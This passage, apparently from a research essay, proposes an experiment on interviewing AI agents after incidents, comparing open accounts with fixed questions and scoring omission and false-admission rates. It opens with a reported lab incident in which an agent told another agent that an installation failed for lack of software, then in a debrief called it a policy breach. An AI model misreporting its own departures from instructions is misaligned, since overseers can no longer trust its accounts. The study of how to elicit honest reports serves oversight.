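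The university laboratory incident comes closest to a comparison. Without being asked, the agent told another agent that the installation had failed because a piece of software was missing. In a later structured debrief, it described the same events as a breach of policy. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that investigators should use structured questions instead of relying on what an agent volunteers. But this was one agent and one incident, and the two accounts had different audiences. The agent may also have learned to call its actions a breach from the corrections it received after the incident.

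A proper test could start with 100 finished runs, half in which the agent broke an instruction and half in which it followed them all. Before any questioning, people would check each log and list every departure from the instructions. For each run, the experimenter would then start two groups of 20 copies of the agent from the same saved state. One group would give an open account and then answer a fixed set of questions, and the other would do the reverse. A third group would read unrelated text as long as the questions and answers before giving its account, to check whether a longer context alone changes what an agent reports.

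Some questions would be neutral, some would ask about real departures, and some would presuppose acts that never happened. The experimenter would choose the false acts at random for each run, so that copies asked about one act could serve as a comparison for copies asked about another. Scorers would see the open accounts without knowing which group they came from, and would calculate two rates:

Omission rate = real departures missing from the report ÷ all real departures in the log

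False-admission rate = reports that admit an act the log rules out ÷ all reports

As in the proposed experiment with witnesses, they would score the open account and the whole interview separately. The results would support the rule if starting with the open account reduced false admissions without increasing omissions in the whole interview. If both orders produced the same results, a developer could choose whichever was more convenient, though the open account would show what the agent volunteers only if it came first.

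More copies can't fully make up for a small number of runs, because the order may have a large effect on one job and none on another. With *R* runs and *n* copies per order, the standard error of the average difference in omission rates is roughly:

√[(*v* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) ÷ *R*]

Here *p* is the chance that a copy omits a departure, and *v* is the variance of the effect of order between runs. Suppose each run has one departure, *p* is 0.3 and *v* is 0.04, so the effect has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 50 runs and 20 copies per order, the standard error is about 3.5 points. Doubling the number of copies reduces it to 3.2 points, while doubling the number of runs reduces it to 2.5.

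The experimenter should repeat the test with different models and with agents that have only a summary of their log. An agent with only a summary may have nothing to check a false suggestion against, so early questions could affect it more than they affect an agent that can read its whole log.
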